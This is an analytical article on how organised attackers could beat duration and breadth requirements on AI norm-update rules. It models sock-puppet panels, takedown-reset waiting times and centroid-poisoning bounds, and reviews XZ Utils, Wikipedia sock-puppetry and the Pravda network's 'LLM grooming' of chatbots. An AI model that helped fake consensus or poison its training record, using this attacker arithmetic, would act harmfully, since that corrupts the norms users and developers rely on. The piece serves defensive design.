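# How patient and disguised campaigns can defeat duration and breadth requirements on AI norm updates

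## What are duration and breadth requirements, and whom are they meant to stop?

Duration and breadth requirements are parts of a *norm update rule*, the stated conditions under which an AI system changes a norm it acts on. A norm is any standing rule about what to do or refuse, such as a rule on whether a patient's past drinking should count when the system helps to rank candidates for a kidney transplant. Under a *duration requirement*, also called a persistence filter, measured support for a change has to stay above a threshold for a set time. Under a *breadth requirement*, or breadth filter, the support has to appear in several distinct groups of people, not only in the total.

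People's values change, and an AI system in wide use should probably change with them, but not in response to every passing mood or whoever is loudest this month. Duration and breadth of support seem like good signs that a change is real, but an organised group with enough patience or enough disguises might be able to fake them. The value of requiring them depends mostly on how hard they are to fake in practice.

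### Why an AI system has to choose which changes to follow

A system whose values never change avoids the problem but has a worse one, because it keeps any moral errors it learned in training. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this case in *ProgressGym* using the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The model also learns those people's moral blind spots. They argue that a model trained on the preferences of a slave-owning society would have learned to accept slavery. Since people also pick up views from the AI systems they use, the model might then have helped to keep slavery acceptable, which the paper calls value lock-in. Qiu and colleagues favour what they named "progress alignment", methods by which an AI system learns how human morality has improved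 over time and continues that improvement.

To let researchers test such methods, they collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of that century. In PG-Follow, the simplest of their three tests, an AI agent questions each century's stand-in and has to keep its own values close to the stand-in's. The test represents each model's values as 19 numbers, computed from its answers to moral questions, and measures how closely the agent's set and the stand-in's point in the same direction. PG-Predict also gives credit for closeness to the values of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the agent's output is used to retrain the human stand-in, and the score depends on the values the stand-in ends up with.

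Of the three tests, PG-Follow is the closest to what a norm update rule is for. An agent loses points if it lags behind the people it follows, so waiting is normally a mistake, though a two-year wait would not register because each step of the test covers a century. This is a sensible way to score an agent against history. But the "people" are models of the written record, and none of the tests includes an organised outsider who would gain by making opinion seem to have moved when it has not. A deployed system gets a new, noisy reading each month of opinion that is still changing, and someone may have manipulated part of that reading.

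Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how noisy the readings are in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could take part in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled to keep participants from recognising them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

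On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time. They did so far more often when some features favored one patient and some the other than when the choice was easy. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often two sessions' models would have picked the same patient. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the trend was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). Models trained to predict a person's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both, depending on the training method.

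The steadier participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went by, a more awkward finding for anyone designing an update rule. They may have been tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case an AI system ought to ignore the shift. Or practice may have helped them work out what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the better guide. The choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues concluded that even a record of choices collected over time does not reveal why a person changed, and that separating legitimate change from arbitrary change would take information about people's reasons.

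The study followed laypeople judging invented cases over a period of days, so it measures the size of short-term fluctuations in judgment but not slow moral change. Most of the people missing from the analysis had dropped out, and those who stayed may well be more stable in their judgments than average.

Suppose 65% of a group favour a change, and every respondent gives the opposite of their settled view one time in five, the top of the range above. A poll will show about 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59% in favour. If 45% favour the change, it will show about 47%. When random reversals are equally common on both sides, they pull every result towards 50%, so they can hide a real majority from a 60% threshold but will hardly ever create a false one. A waiting period is therefore mainly meant to stop pushes that move many people, or many accounts, in the same direction at once, rather than individual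 carelessness.

### The rule in words and symbols

A record of choices does not include the reasons for them, so a norm update rule relies instead on how long support has lasted and how widely it has spread, both of which a poll can measure. The following example uses specific numbers for each.

A developer polls five groups every month, with 1,000, 1,000, 500, 300 and 200 respondents. The groups could be regions, faiths or age bands. Enrolment is open, so anyone who claims to belong to a group can join its panel. The AI system adopts a change to a norm when support has been at least 60% in four of the five groups for 24 consecutive months. It undoes the change only when support has been below 40% in four of the five for the same length of time.

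In symbols, let s_g(t) be the share of respondents in group g who support the change in month t. Let U(t) be the number of groups with s_g(t) ≥ 0.60, and D(t) the number with s_g(t) < 0.40. The state of the norm is x(t), which is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new. Then:

- x(t) = 1 if x(t−1) = 0 and U was at least 4 in every month from t−23 to t;
- x(t) = 0 if x(t−1) = 1 and D was at least 4 in every month from t−23 to t;
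- x(t) = x(t−1) in all other cases.

So the designer chooses four numbers: the two thresholds, how many groups must pass, and for how many months in a row. The four groups can differ from month to month. If only three groups reach 60% in any month, even the twenty-third, the count goes back to zero.

The breadth requirement matters when support is uneven across groups. If the two groups of 1,000 favoured a change at 80% and the other three at 30%, 1,900 of the 3,000 respondents would support it. That is 63%, enough to pass a 60% test on the total, but the norm would stay in place because only two groups would pass. The requirement can also let a change through with minority support, because a panel of 200 counts as much as a panel of 1,000. If one of the large groups gave no support and every other group gave 60%, the change would pass with the support of 1,200 of the 3,000 respondents. A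 designer could prevent this by adding a condition on the total, which the example leaves out.

The system requires more support to adopt a change (60%) than to keep it (40%). This gap is called *hysteresis*, a term from physics for systems whose present state depends on their history as well as on current forces. Between the two thresholds, the rule leaves the norm as it is, to keep it stable. With a single threshold at 60%, a norm whose support drifted slightly above the line for two years and slightly below it for the next two could switch back and forth indefinitely, and users would have trouble knowing what the system would do.

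Suppose an attacker wants to change a norm, and the proposal has 45% genuine support in every group. It needs another 15 points in each of at least four groups, and honest polling will keep showing that gap unless opinion changes.

### How developers take in public views now

No developer is known to have published a rule of this kind. The norm update rule is a proposal, and developers currently use a mixture of surveys, consultations and staff judgement instead.

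OpenAI publishes the norms for its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually prompts a revision: public feedback, problems that staff notice in testing, changes in the company's safety policies, and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad set of people from different departments approves the final text. The post sets no minimum time for which support must last and no minimum number of groups in which it must appear. The company wants the document to be able to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target", an aim close to the reasoning behind hysteresis, but it relies on people's judgement to achieve this.

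OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec far sooner than a 24-month wait would allow. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five core values. The previous version dated from 18 August, about ten weeks earlier, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. Infobae adds that OpenAI plans to keep improving the document based on research, real use and public comments.

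OpenAI's most systematic attempt to bring in outside opinion, *Collective alignment* (2025), looks more like one month of the example poll. It surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and after internal review OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

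Judged as a norm update rule, this exercise has no duration requirement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time. It has the beginnings of a breadth requirement, because the researchers concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, but they announced no threshold. It is probably harder to fill with false members than the example, because the researchers chose the participants instead of letting anyone join.

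Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried something similar. In a 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution, a list of principles for an AI system, and Anthropic trained a model on it (*Collective Constitutional AI*). The public's version agreed with the in-house one in some areas and differed in others. A different document, *Claude's Constitution*, now governs Claude. Anthropic describes it as the final authority on its vision for the model, and says it published the document partly to get useful feedback from readers. The company has also held talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution's content (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*). These talks give the process some breadth, but they don't involve counting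 votes.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage promising to revise the constitution as the company's understanding improves, and complains that nothing specifies who must approve a revision. The post also argues that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. This is a fair objection to duration requirements generally, because a two-year wait makes a bad first draft as hard to change as a good one.

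Feedback training is the least formal channel. Raters' comparisons go into the training data and shift how the model behaves, without anyone having to name a norm or measure support for changing it. Qiu and colleagues criticized current methods of this kind for leaving out time entirely.

In the surveys and consultations, people at the company review the public's answers before deciding whether to change the norm, which provides some defence. When OpenAI's reviewers considered the survey proposals, they weighed whether a more permissive rule might allow mass manipulation, a risk that people's rankings of four answers do not show. A fixed rule gives up some of this judgement in return for predictability. Reformers know what they have to achieve, and the company cannot quietly ignore them once they have achieved it, but attackers can read the thresholds too.

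### Who fails the test, and who might pass it

Some threats don't last long enough to satisfy the example rule. A fad can be sincere and spread through all five groups, but if enthusiasm fades after a year, the count never reaches 24. A brigade is a crowd from one online community that rushes into a poll or comment channel together. If its members describe themselves truthfully when they sign up, they will probably swell only one or two groups. If they spread themselves across the groups, they still have to come back every month for two years, which people who joined in for an afternoon are unlikely to do. A one-off flood of feedback, whether from angry users or from a script, achieves even less. If it lifted all five groups to 70% for three months, the count would reach three and then return to zero.

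Nobody is keeping these threats going. A *patient attacker*, by contrast, is an organised actor able to wait out a duration requirement, such as a government, or a company or movement with steady funds and a reason to care about one norm for years. We assume that this attacker knows the rule, including every threshold, and works only through what the rule measures. Someone who could bribe the developer's staff or alter the tallies would defeat any norm update rule, and preventing that requires other safeguards.

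An organised and persistent actor is not necessarily an attacker. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that individuals acting alone cannot change what counts as appropriate behaviour among strangers, but deliberate collective action can. If they are right, a rule that shut out every organised campaign would shut out an ordinary way in which norms improve. The example rule counts months and groups, and does not test for the usual marks of an attack, which are concealment and deceit, such as false identities or a hidden organiser.

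That leaves a patient attacker with four routes, which can be combined.

- **Waiting.** The attacker keeps the campaign running for as long as the rule requires, and starts again if the count is broken. Two years is a long time for a crowd of volunteers and may be a routine planning period for an institution.
- **Faking breadth.** Because enrolment is open, the attacker can fill the panels with *sock puppets*, accounts that pose as independent people but are run by someone else. A developer might try to get round this by inferring the groups from how people vote, using a *bridging algorithm*, a scoring method that rewards approval from people who usually disagree; the attacker then has to imitate disagreement as well.
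- **Small steps.** The rule applies to a change in a norm, and somebody has to decide what counts as a change. An attacker may be able to divide an unpopular proposal into pieces that each have enough support, or that look too slight for anyone to put to the polls.
- **Real persuasion.** The attacker moves opinion from 45% to above 60% by actually changing people's minds. This is *induced change*, as opposed to *organic change*, which arises from people's own experience, argument and reflection without a hidden organiser. Every respondent would be real and every answer sincere, and the AI system would adopt the new norm exactly as its designers intended, so it is not obvious that anyone has beaten the rule at all.

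## What does a waiting period cost an attacker who can wait?

Suppose the attacker in the example fills the panels with enough sock puppets to lift four groups from 45% to above 60%. Setting up the accounts costs S, and keeping them answering the monthly poll costs c a month. If nobody is looking for them, a 24-month requirement costs the attacker S + 24c and a 48-month requirement costs S + 48c. Doubling the wait at most doubles the total cost, and the increase is smaller if most of the money goes on setup.

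The delay itself may deter some attackers. A two-year wait, for example, is too long for someone who needs the norm changed before next year's election. But a patient attacker can budget for the wait, and honest reformers have to wait just as long.

### Takedowns restart the clock

When the developer discovers and removes the sock puppets, measured support falls back to 45%, fewer than four groups pass, and the count of months returns to zero. The attacker can build a new set of accounts but has to start the waiting period again.

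Let q be the probability of a takedown in any one month, the same every month and independent of what happened before. A month with a takedown doesn't count, and the attacker starts again the month after. Write E_T for the average number of months until the attacker has had T clean months in a row. To get there, the attacker first has to collect T−1 clean months, which takes E_(T−1) months on average, and then needs one more. With probability q that last month brings a takedown, and the whole wait begins again. So

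E_T = E_(T−1) + 1 + q·E_T, which rearranges to E_T = (E_(T−1) + 1)/(1−q).

Starting from E_0 = 0 and applying this T times gives the sum 1/(1−q) + 1/(1−q)² + … + 1/(1−q)^T. That is a geometric series, and it adds up to

E_T = ((1−q)^(−T) − 1)/q.

In the eighteenth century, Abraham de Moivre asked how likely an unbroken run of successes is in a given number of trials. *The Probability of a Run* (Villarino, 2008) sets out the classical solution, a formula that encodes the probability that no such run has appeared after each number of trials. Adding up those probabilities gives the same expression for the average wait.

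Average months until the attacker succeeds:

| Clean months required | No takedowns | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 68 |
| 24 | 24 | 27 | 48.5 | 1,054 |
| 48 | 48 | 62 | 215 | about 224,000 |

At a 1% monthly risk of takedown, an attacker needs about 27 months on average to meet a 24-month requirement. At 5% the average wait is four years, and at 20% it is 88 years. Lengthening the requirement from 24 to 48 months slightly more than doubles the wait at 1%, but at 5% it more than quadruples it, to about 18 years. The effect depends on how the requirement compares with the average gap between takedowns, which is 1/q months for a monthly risk q (20 months when q is 5%). A requirement much shorter than that gap adds little wait beyond its own length, while one much longer is close to hopeless for the attacker.

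The protection a waiting period gives depends mostly on how closely the developer looks for campaigns during it. A developer who waits four years but never looks for false accounts has less protection than one who waits a year and finds a fifth of campaigns each month.

The attacker also loses a set of accounts in each takedown. An appendix to *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026), a paper about quantum computers in which the same problem arises, proves that the number of failures before k successes in a row follows a geometric distribution with parameter p^k, where p is the chance of success in one trial. For the attacker, p is 1−q, so the average number of lost sets is (1−q)^(−T) − 1. With a 24-month requirement, the average is 0.3 sets when q is 1%, 2.4 when it is 5% and 211 when it is 20%. If a replacement set costs R, the expected total cost is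 S + E_T·(c + qR).

The same distribution gives the chance of succeeding at the first attempt, (1−q)^T. For 24 months, this is 79% when q is 1%, 29% when q is 5% and 0.5% when q is 20%. The 5% case looks rather worse for the developer here than in the table, because more than a quarter of attackers would finish in exactly two years, even though the average wait is four. If ten such attackers independently targeted ten different norms, the chance that at least one succeeded at the first attempt would be about 97%.

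### How large is q?

Nobody has measured q for a norm update rule, and it must vary greatly with the attacker's skill. Clumsy attackers are easier to study. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, examined 734,173 accounts on X that posted mostly in Chinese but appeared in the stream of posts that X labels as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. They called an account coordinated if at least half of its posts used wordings that more than three accounts had posted and at least one account had posted more than three times. When the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.79% of these accounts.

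Accounts like these would probably have little chance of 24 clean months. But most of their posts were non-political, and the researchers could identify them because they repeatedly copied the same text. An attacker with two years to prepare would presumably avoid that mistake. The study suggests that q is high for a careless campaign, but it provides very little evidence about a careful one. A waiting period combined with ordinary spam control may therefore stop the less competent attackers but miss the few who are most important to stop.

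The formula also assumes that old accounts are as likely to be caught as new ones, which may be wrong. Suppose a new set of accounts has a 20% chance of being caught in each of its first three months and a 1% chance in each month after that, because early mistakes give most campaigns away and an account with a long history looks more trustworthy. The average wait is then the sum of the chances of surviving 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T−1 months, divided by the chance of surviving all T. A 24-month requirement takes an average of 29 months to meet, and a 48-month requirement takes 65. Doubling the requirement again only slightly more than doubles the wait, even though a fifth of new campaigns fail in their first month. For a longer requirement to increase the wait much more than proportionally, someone has to keep checking accounts that have already passed inspection. The risk could also rise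 over time, if investigators learn from one takedown what to look for in the next.

### Honest movements face the same formula

A real reform movement can look much like a campaign of sock puppets. Its members join in the same week, repeat the same slogans and answer the poll the same way because an organiser asked them to. If the developer mistakes them for false accounts and discards their answers, their count also returns to zero. If this mistake has probability f each month and the rule requires T consecutive months of support, the average wait is ((1−f)^(−T) − 1)/f months. With a 5% monthly risk, a movement will need about four years on average to satisfy a two-year rule.

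The developer therefore needs a large gap between q and f. If scrutiny has a 20% chance of catching an attacker each month (q) and a 2% chance of catching an honest movement (f), a 24-month requirement delays the attacker by 88 years on average and the honest movement by 31 months, which is an excellent trade. Extending the requirement to 48 months would then be a bad idea, because 24 months was already enough to defeat the attacker and the honest movement would have to wait 82 months.

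Estimates of f are no easier to find than estimates of q. Ichikawa and colleagues also sampled 57,200 Chinese-language accounts that did not meet their definition of coordination, and X had suspended 22.0% of them. Some of the suspended accounts were probably spammers of another kind. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, and the researchers warn against reading the figures as a measure of accuracy. Losing a few members also would not reset a movement's count. Still, the suspension rate makes it hard to assume that f is zero.

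Random polling error can end a run, just as a mistaken takedown can. If support dips to 59% in two of the five groups for one month, the run is over, even if the dip is only noise. An attacker can guard against this by adding accounts until every group is well above the threshold. Honest reformers can't do this, so a movement with real support of 62% may fail by a point or two for years.

### Averaging slowly instead of counting months

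Instead of using a waiting period, a developer could have the AI system hold a position M on a scale from 0 (the old norm) to 1 (the new one) and move it a little each month towards the latest reading of opinion. Feedback training already works loosely like this. Smaller steps would seem to make such a system harder to capture.

Let λ be the fraction of the gap that M closes each month, v the average position of honest respondents, a the attacker's position, and ν the share of the signal that the attacker supplies. Next month's position is

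M' = (1−λ)M + λ[(1−ν)v + νa].

M stops moving when M' = M. Putting that into the equation, λ cancels, and the resting point is

M* = (1−ν)v + νa.

The distance to M* is multiplied by (1−λ) every month, so after t months M_t = M* + (1−λ)^t·(M_0 − M*). The step size λ determines how fast the system approaches its resting point M*, but doesn't affect where that point is.

Suppose honest opinion is at v = 0, an attacker with a share ν = 0.2 always answers a = 1, and M starts at 0. After 24 months, M is about 0.14 when λ = 0.05 and about 0.04 when λ = 0.01. M approaches 0.2 in both cases, but covering 95% of that distance takes just under five years when λ = 0.05 and about 25 years when λ = 0.01. A small λ therefore delays the attacker, possibly for longer than most organisations could wait.

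Honest change is delayed at the same rate. With no attacker, if every respondent moved from 0 to 1 overnight, M would reach 0.71 after two years at λ = 0.05 but only 0.21 at λ = 0.01. At the lower λ, two years of unanimous honest support would move M about as far as an attacker with a fifth of the signal eventually moves it.

Takedowns are also much less effective here. If the developer removes the false accounts after 24 months at λ = 0.05, M falls from 0.142 to 0.135 the following month, and new accounts can continue from there. Under the counting rule, the attacker would have been back at zero. A developer could recover that advantage by keeping the full record and recalculating M without the false answers, if it can identify them.

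If neither λ nor the occasional takedown protects the system, only ν and the level of M at which the system changes its behaviour can protect it. An attacker who supplies a fifth of the signal can never push M past 0.5 while honest opinion stays at 0. But if honest opinion is at 0.4, M settles at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52, so the same attacker can push M past 0.5 by waiting long enough.

### A learner that an attacker can drag

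Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved more general results for a security program that watches for unusual data, such as strange requests to a web server. The program keeps the average, or centroid, of the points it has accepted and raises an alarm at any new point farther than a fixed radius r from the centroid. It updates the centroid with each point it accepts because normal traffic changes over time. The attacker wants the program to accept a malicious point A that now lies outside the radius, and can send new points but cannot alter old ones.

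The attacker's best move is to place a point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of A. The program accepts it and the centre shifts slightly, which moves the edge closer to A, and the attacker repeats the move from the new edge. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by D, the distance the centre has travelled towards A divided by r. With n points in memory at the start and i attack points added, the outcome depends on what the program forgets:

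- If it remembers everything, D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. The effort grows exponentially with the distance.
- If it keeps a window of fixed size n, D = i/n, so the attacker needs nD points. The effort grows only linearly.

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1,718 points against unlimited memory and 1,000 against a window. Moving it by five radii takes about 147,000 points against unlimited memory and 5,000 against a window. The linear formula is exact when each new point displaces one point's worth of the current average, and it holds on average when the program discards a point at random. Kloft and Laskov expected that discarding the old point most similar to the new one would be safer, but in simulations the attacker's progress was still linear.

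Nelson and Joseph had already found the exponential result in 2006. It suggests using unlimited memory, but as Kloft and Laskov point out, a program that never discards old data can hardly adjust to legitimate change, which was the reason for updating it. For norms, the delay would be severe. If a system had recorded 20 years of opinion at 0 and everybody then switched to 1, an average over the whole record would take another 20 years to reach one half.

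Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies every new point. When the attacker supplies only a share ν, and i now counts all new points, honest ones included, the expected displacement is

E(D_i) = (1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i) · ν/(1−ν),

and it never exceeds ν/(1−ν), however long the attack goes on. The farther the centre drifts, the harder the honest points pull it back, until the two pulls balance. A share of 5% can move the centre by 0.053 of a radius on average, and a share of 20% by 0.25. This is the slow averaging of the previous example with λ = 1/n. The ceiling is 0.25 and not 0.2 because the attacker's points always stay one radius ahead of the centre, where the earlier attacker kept giving the same answer.

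The bound also relies on the program accepting every honest point. As the centre moves, honest points on the far side begin to fall outside the radius, and the program rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore limit the share of honest points rejected to α. If the share exceeds α, the program returns to a safe state and stops updating for a time. The ceiling then becomes (ν + α(1−ν))/((1−ν)(1−α)), which for ν = 0.15 and α = 0.005 is 0.182, barely above the 0.176 that the simpler formula gives. An attacker could still try to limit the drift so that the rejected share stays just below α.

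Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on real web traffic and gave the fullest account in their journal version (2012). They recorded 145,069 requests to a research institute's servers over ten days, sampled 2,950 of them as normal data, and took 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. An attacker with full control of the incoming data had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the training points before the program accepted the exploit. For an attacker who controlled only part of the traffic, the formula predicted that the share needed would be between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the exploit. The prediction of 15.2%, for the hardest exploit, agreed closely with a simulation in which the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

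These percentages shouldn't be applied to norms. All 20 exploits lay within a fifth of a radius of the accepted region, so the attacker had only a short distance to cover. The program also rejects points outside its radius, which limits the influence of any single point, whereas an opinion poll accepts the most extreme answer on the form from the first day.

In the model, honest data scatter around a fixed centre, but real honest opinion moves, and a norm update rule is meant to follow it. When honest opinion, v, changes slowly, the averaging formula limits the attacker's extra pull to ν(a − v), but a developer who sees only the mixture cannot tell how much of a drift comes from v and how much from the attacker. People also pick up views from the AI systems they use, as Qiu and colleagues stressed, whereas web requests do not change in response to the program's average. If honest respondents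 took half of their position from the system's current norm and kept the other half at 0, the ceiling for a 20% attacker would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. If they took all of it from the system, an attacker with any share above zero could eventually pull the norm all the way to the attacker's own position.

The bound on the attacker's gain depends on the cap on ν, which is also an assumption. Kloft and Laskov defend the cap on grounds of cost, since supplying a fifth of the traffic to a busy website would be very expensive. But in a panel of 200 people with open enrolment, 50 extra accounts would supply a fifth of the answers.

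## Have real attackers waited years to earn trust or shift a record?

Nobody is known to have attacked a norm update rule, since no developer is known to use one. But organised actors have spent years on other targets where a long record or many supporting voices can earn influence: a software project, an online encyclopedia and the web pages that chatbots read. A few succeeded for a time or came close, while others kept going for just as long and reached almost no one.

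### XZ Utils: two years to win over one volunteer

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In February 2024, after helping with the project for more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor. This hidden code let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer without logging in.

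The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the campaign from emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024):

- **October 2021.** Tan sends a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More patches follow, and they still look fine in retrospect.
- **April to June 2022.** People calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complain that Collin is too slow and urge him to hand over to someone else.
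- **June 2022.** Collin replies that Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already".
- **December 2022.** Tan can now add code directly.
- **March 2023.** Tan publishes a release for the first time.
- **February 2024.** Tan adds the backdoor and releases it.
- **March 2024.** Tan and several unknown accounts press Linux distributions to adopt the new version.

The attacker gained direct access after 14 months and added the backdoor almost 28 months after the first patch, slightly longer than the example rule's 24-month wait. Collin seems to have had no formal test for a co-maintainer. He had a long run of real, useful work to judge by, and pressure from what looked like several impatient users. Those users were probably a *synthetic consensus*, a false appearance of agreement among independent people. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data,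 and Cox thinks they were likely fakes. An Ars Technica passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) adds that Kumar, Ens and several others had never posted to the list before.

A few personas were enough because they had to convince only one person, Collin. He had told the list that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested he give up part of the project.

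In the email *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), the software engineer Andres Freund explained that he found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on his test system were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund published the email on 29 March, five weeks after Tan added the backdoor. Most of the Linux versions that included it were still pre-releases.

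The attacker spent two years earning enough trust to control XZ, then lost the benefit almost at once. Even if Freund had not found the backdoor, it might not have lasted. It relied on a link to XZ from another Linux component, which the attacker did not control, and that component's developers were about to remove the link.

### Wikipedia: a false candidate and a real clique

English Wikipedia chooses its administrators, who can block users and delete pages, through a public discussion in which editors vote. In October 2021 an account called Eostrix, which was two years old and had made 22,000 edits, stood for the role. The archived page, *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), records 123 votes in favour, one against and two neutral. But the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the site's most serious disputes, blocked the account before voting ended.

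The committee had concluded that Eostrix was a sock puppet of Icewhiz, an editor banned by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia (The Signpost, *Arbitration report*, 2021). *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) quotes a committee member who credited one colleague with pursuing the case "for quite some time" and thought the attempt would probably have succeeded without that work. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny the charge, and someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it. The committee was not unanimous and published little or no evidence, so outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust.

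The 123 supporters may all have been honest. They judged a record that was mostly what it appeared to be, and no one could have learned from the vote count who had built it. Some editors proposed checking every candidate's connection data automatically, but others replied that the data would not have exposed this account.

In the comments under the article, two readers estimated how much time the disguise took. One allowed two minutes for each of the 22,000 edits and got more than 700 hours. The other pointed out that only about 8,500 edits were to articles and that software had made 84% of those, which left about 48 hours of manual work on articles. The lower figure is probably too low because it omits discussions and other behind-the-scenes work. Even 700 hours is only about four months of full-time work, spread over two years.

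The capture of Croatian Wikipedia lasted much longer and depended less on disguise. According to a 2021 Wikimedia Foundation assessment, a group of administrators had de facto control of the site from 2011 to 2020. They and their allies filled articles with historical revisionism and Croatian far-right views. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's description of them as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". They were real people, and they held the posts that ordinary editors would have turned to for help.

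Croatian newspapers reported Croatian Wikipedia's slant in 2013, and the education minister told pupils not to rely on the site, but the group kept control for another seven years. Editors from other Wikipedias could discuss the problem on a shared site, through a process called a request for comment, but The Signpost (2021) quotes the assessment on the "evident failure" of that process to fix it. Discovering a campaign does not restart a waiting period if nobody has the power to act on the discovery.

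The community was also small. A recent count gave Croatian Wikipedia about 490 active editors and 13 administrators. According to the assessment, part of the cause was that closely related languages have separate Wikipedias, which may have scattered the editors who could have outvoted the group. Nine years of control would satisfy any plausible duration requirement. A breadth requirement might have worked better if it had counted Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editors as separate groups, but only if someone outside the clique had done the counting.

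### The Pravda network: millions of articles for chatbots to find

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper of that name, publishes large amounts of text that few people read. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. The network began in April 2022, and the French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. Its operators copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

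The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, suspected that the network's intended readers were AI systems. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with a story so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers called this only the network's "potential intent".

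The evidence about another Russian outfit, the Social Design Agency, is more direct. The Ukrainian news site Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents dated from May 2023 to April 2026. They include a plan for about 200,000 German web pages, with at least 100 edits a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The agency also proposed a Wikipedia-like site in Armenia less than two months before an election there. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later blocked. These are proposals from a contractor that presumably wanted the work, so they are good evidence of its intent but not of results.

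Researchers disagree widely about how much of this material reaches chatbot users. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots with different questions and found far less repetition (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Misinformation Review, 2025). Three tests from 2026 widen the range of results. The German broadcaster NDR looked for citations of the network, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The think tank Demos studied claims from a separate Russian group, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, covers Kremlin-aligned sites in general.

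| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked neutrally, with the claim assumed true, and by a user seeking misinformation | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% repeated the claim; 12% linked to the network's false stories |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions on well-known and obscure claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited the network |
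| NDR, in Centrum.cz, 2026 | 30 queries | 30 | 2 cited the network |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice | 3,000 from 5 models | About one in six supported or amplified the claims |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | About 70% repeated the claim |

The prompts explain much of the difference. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes he did, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or tried to extract misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the neutral third, so we can't tell from its 34% figure what an ordinary, curious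 user would see.

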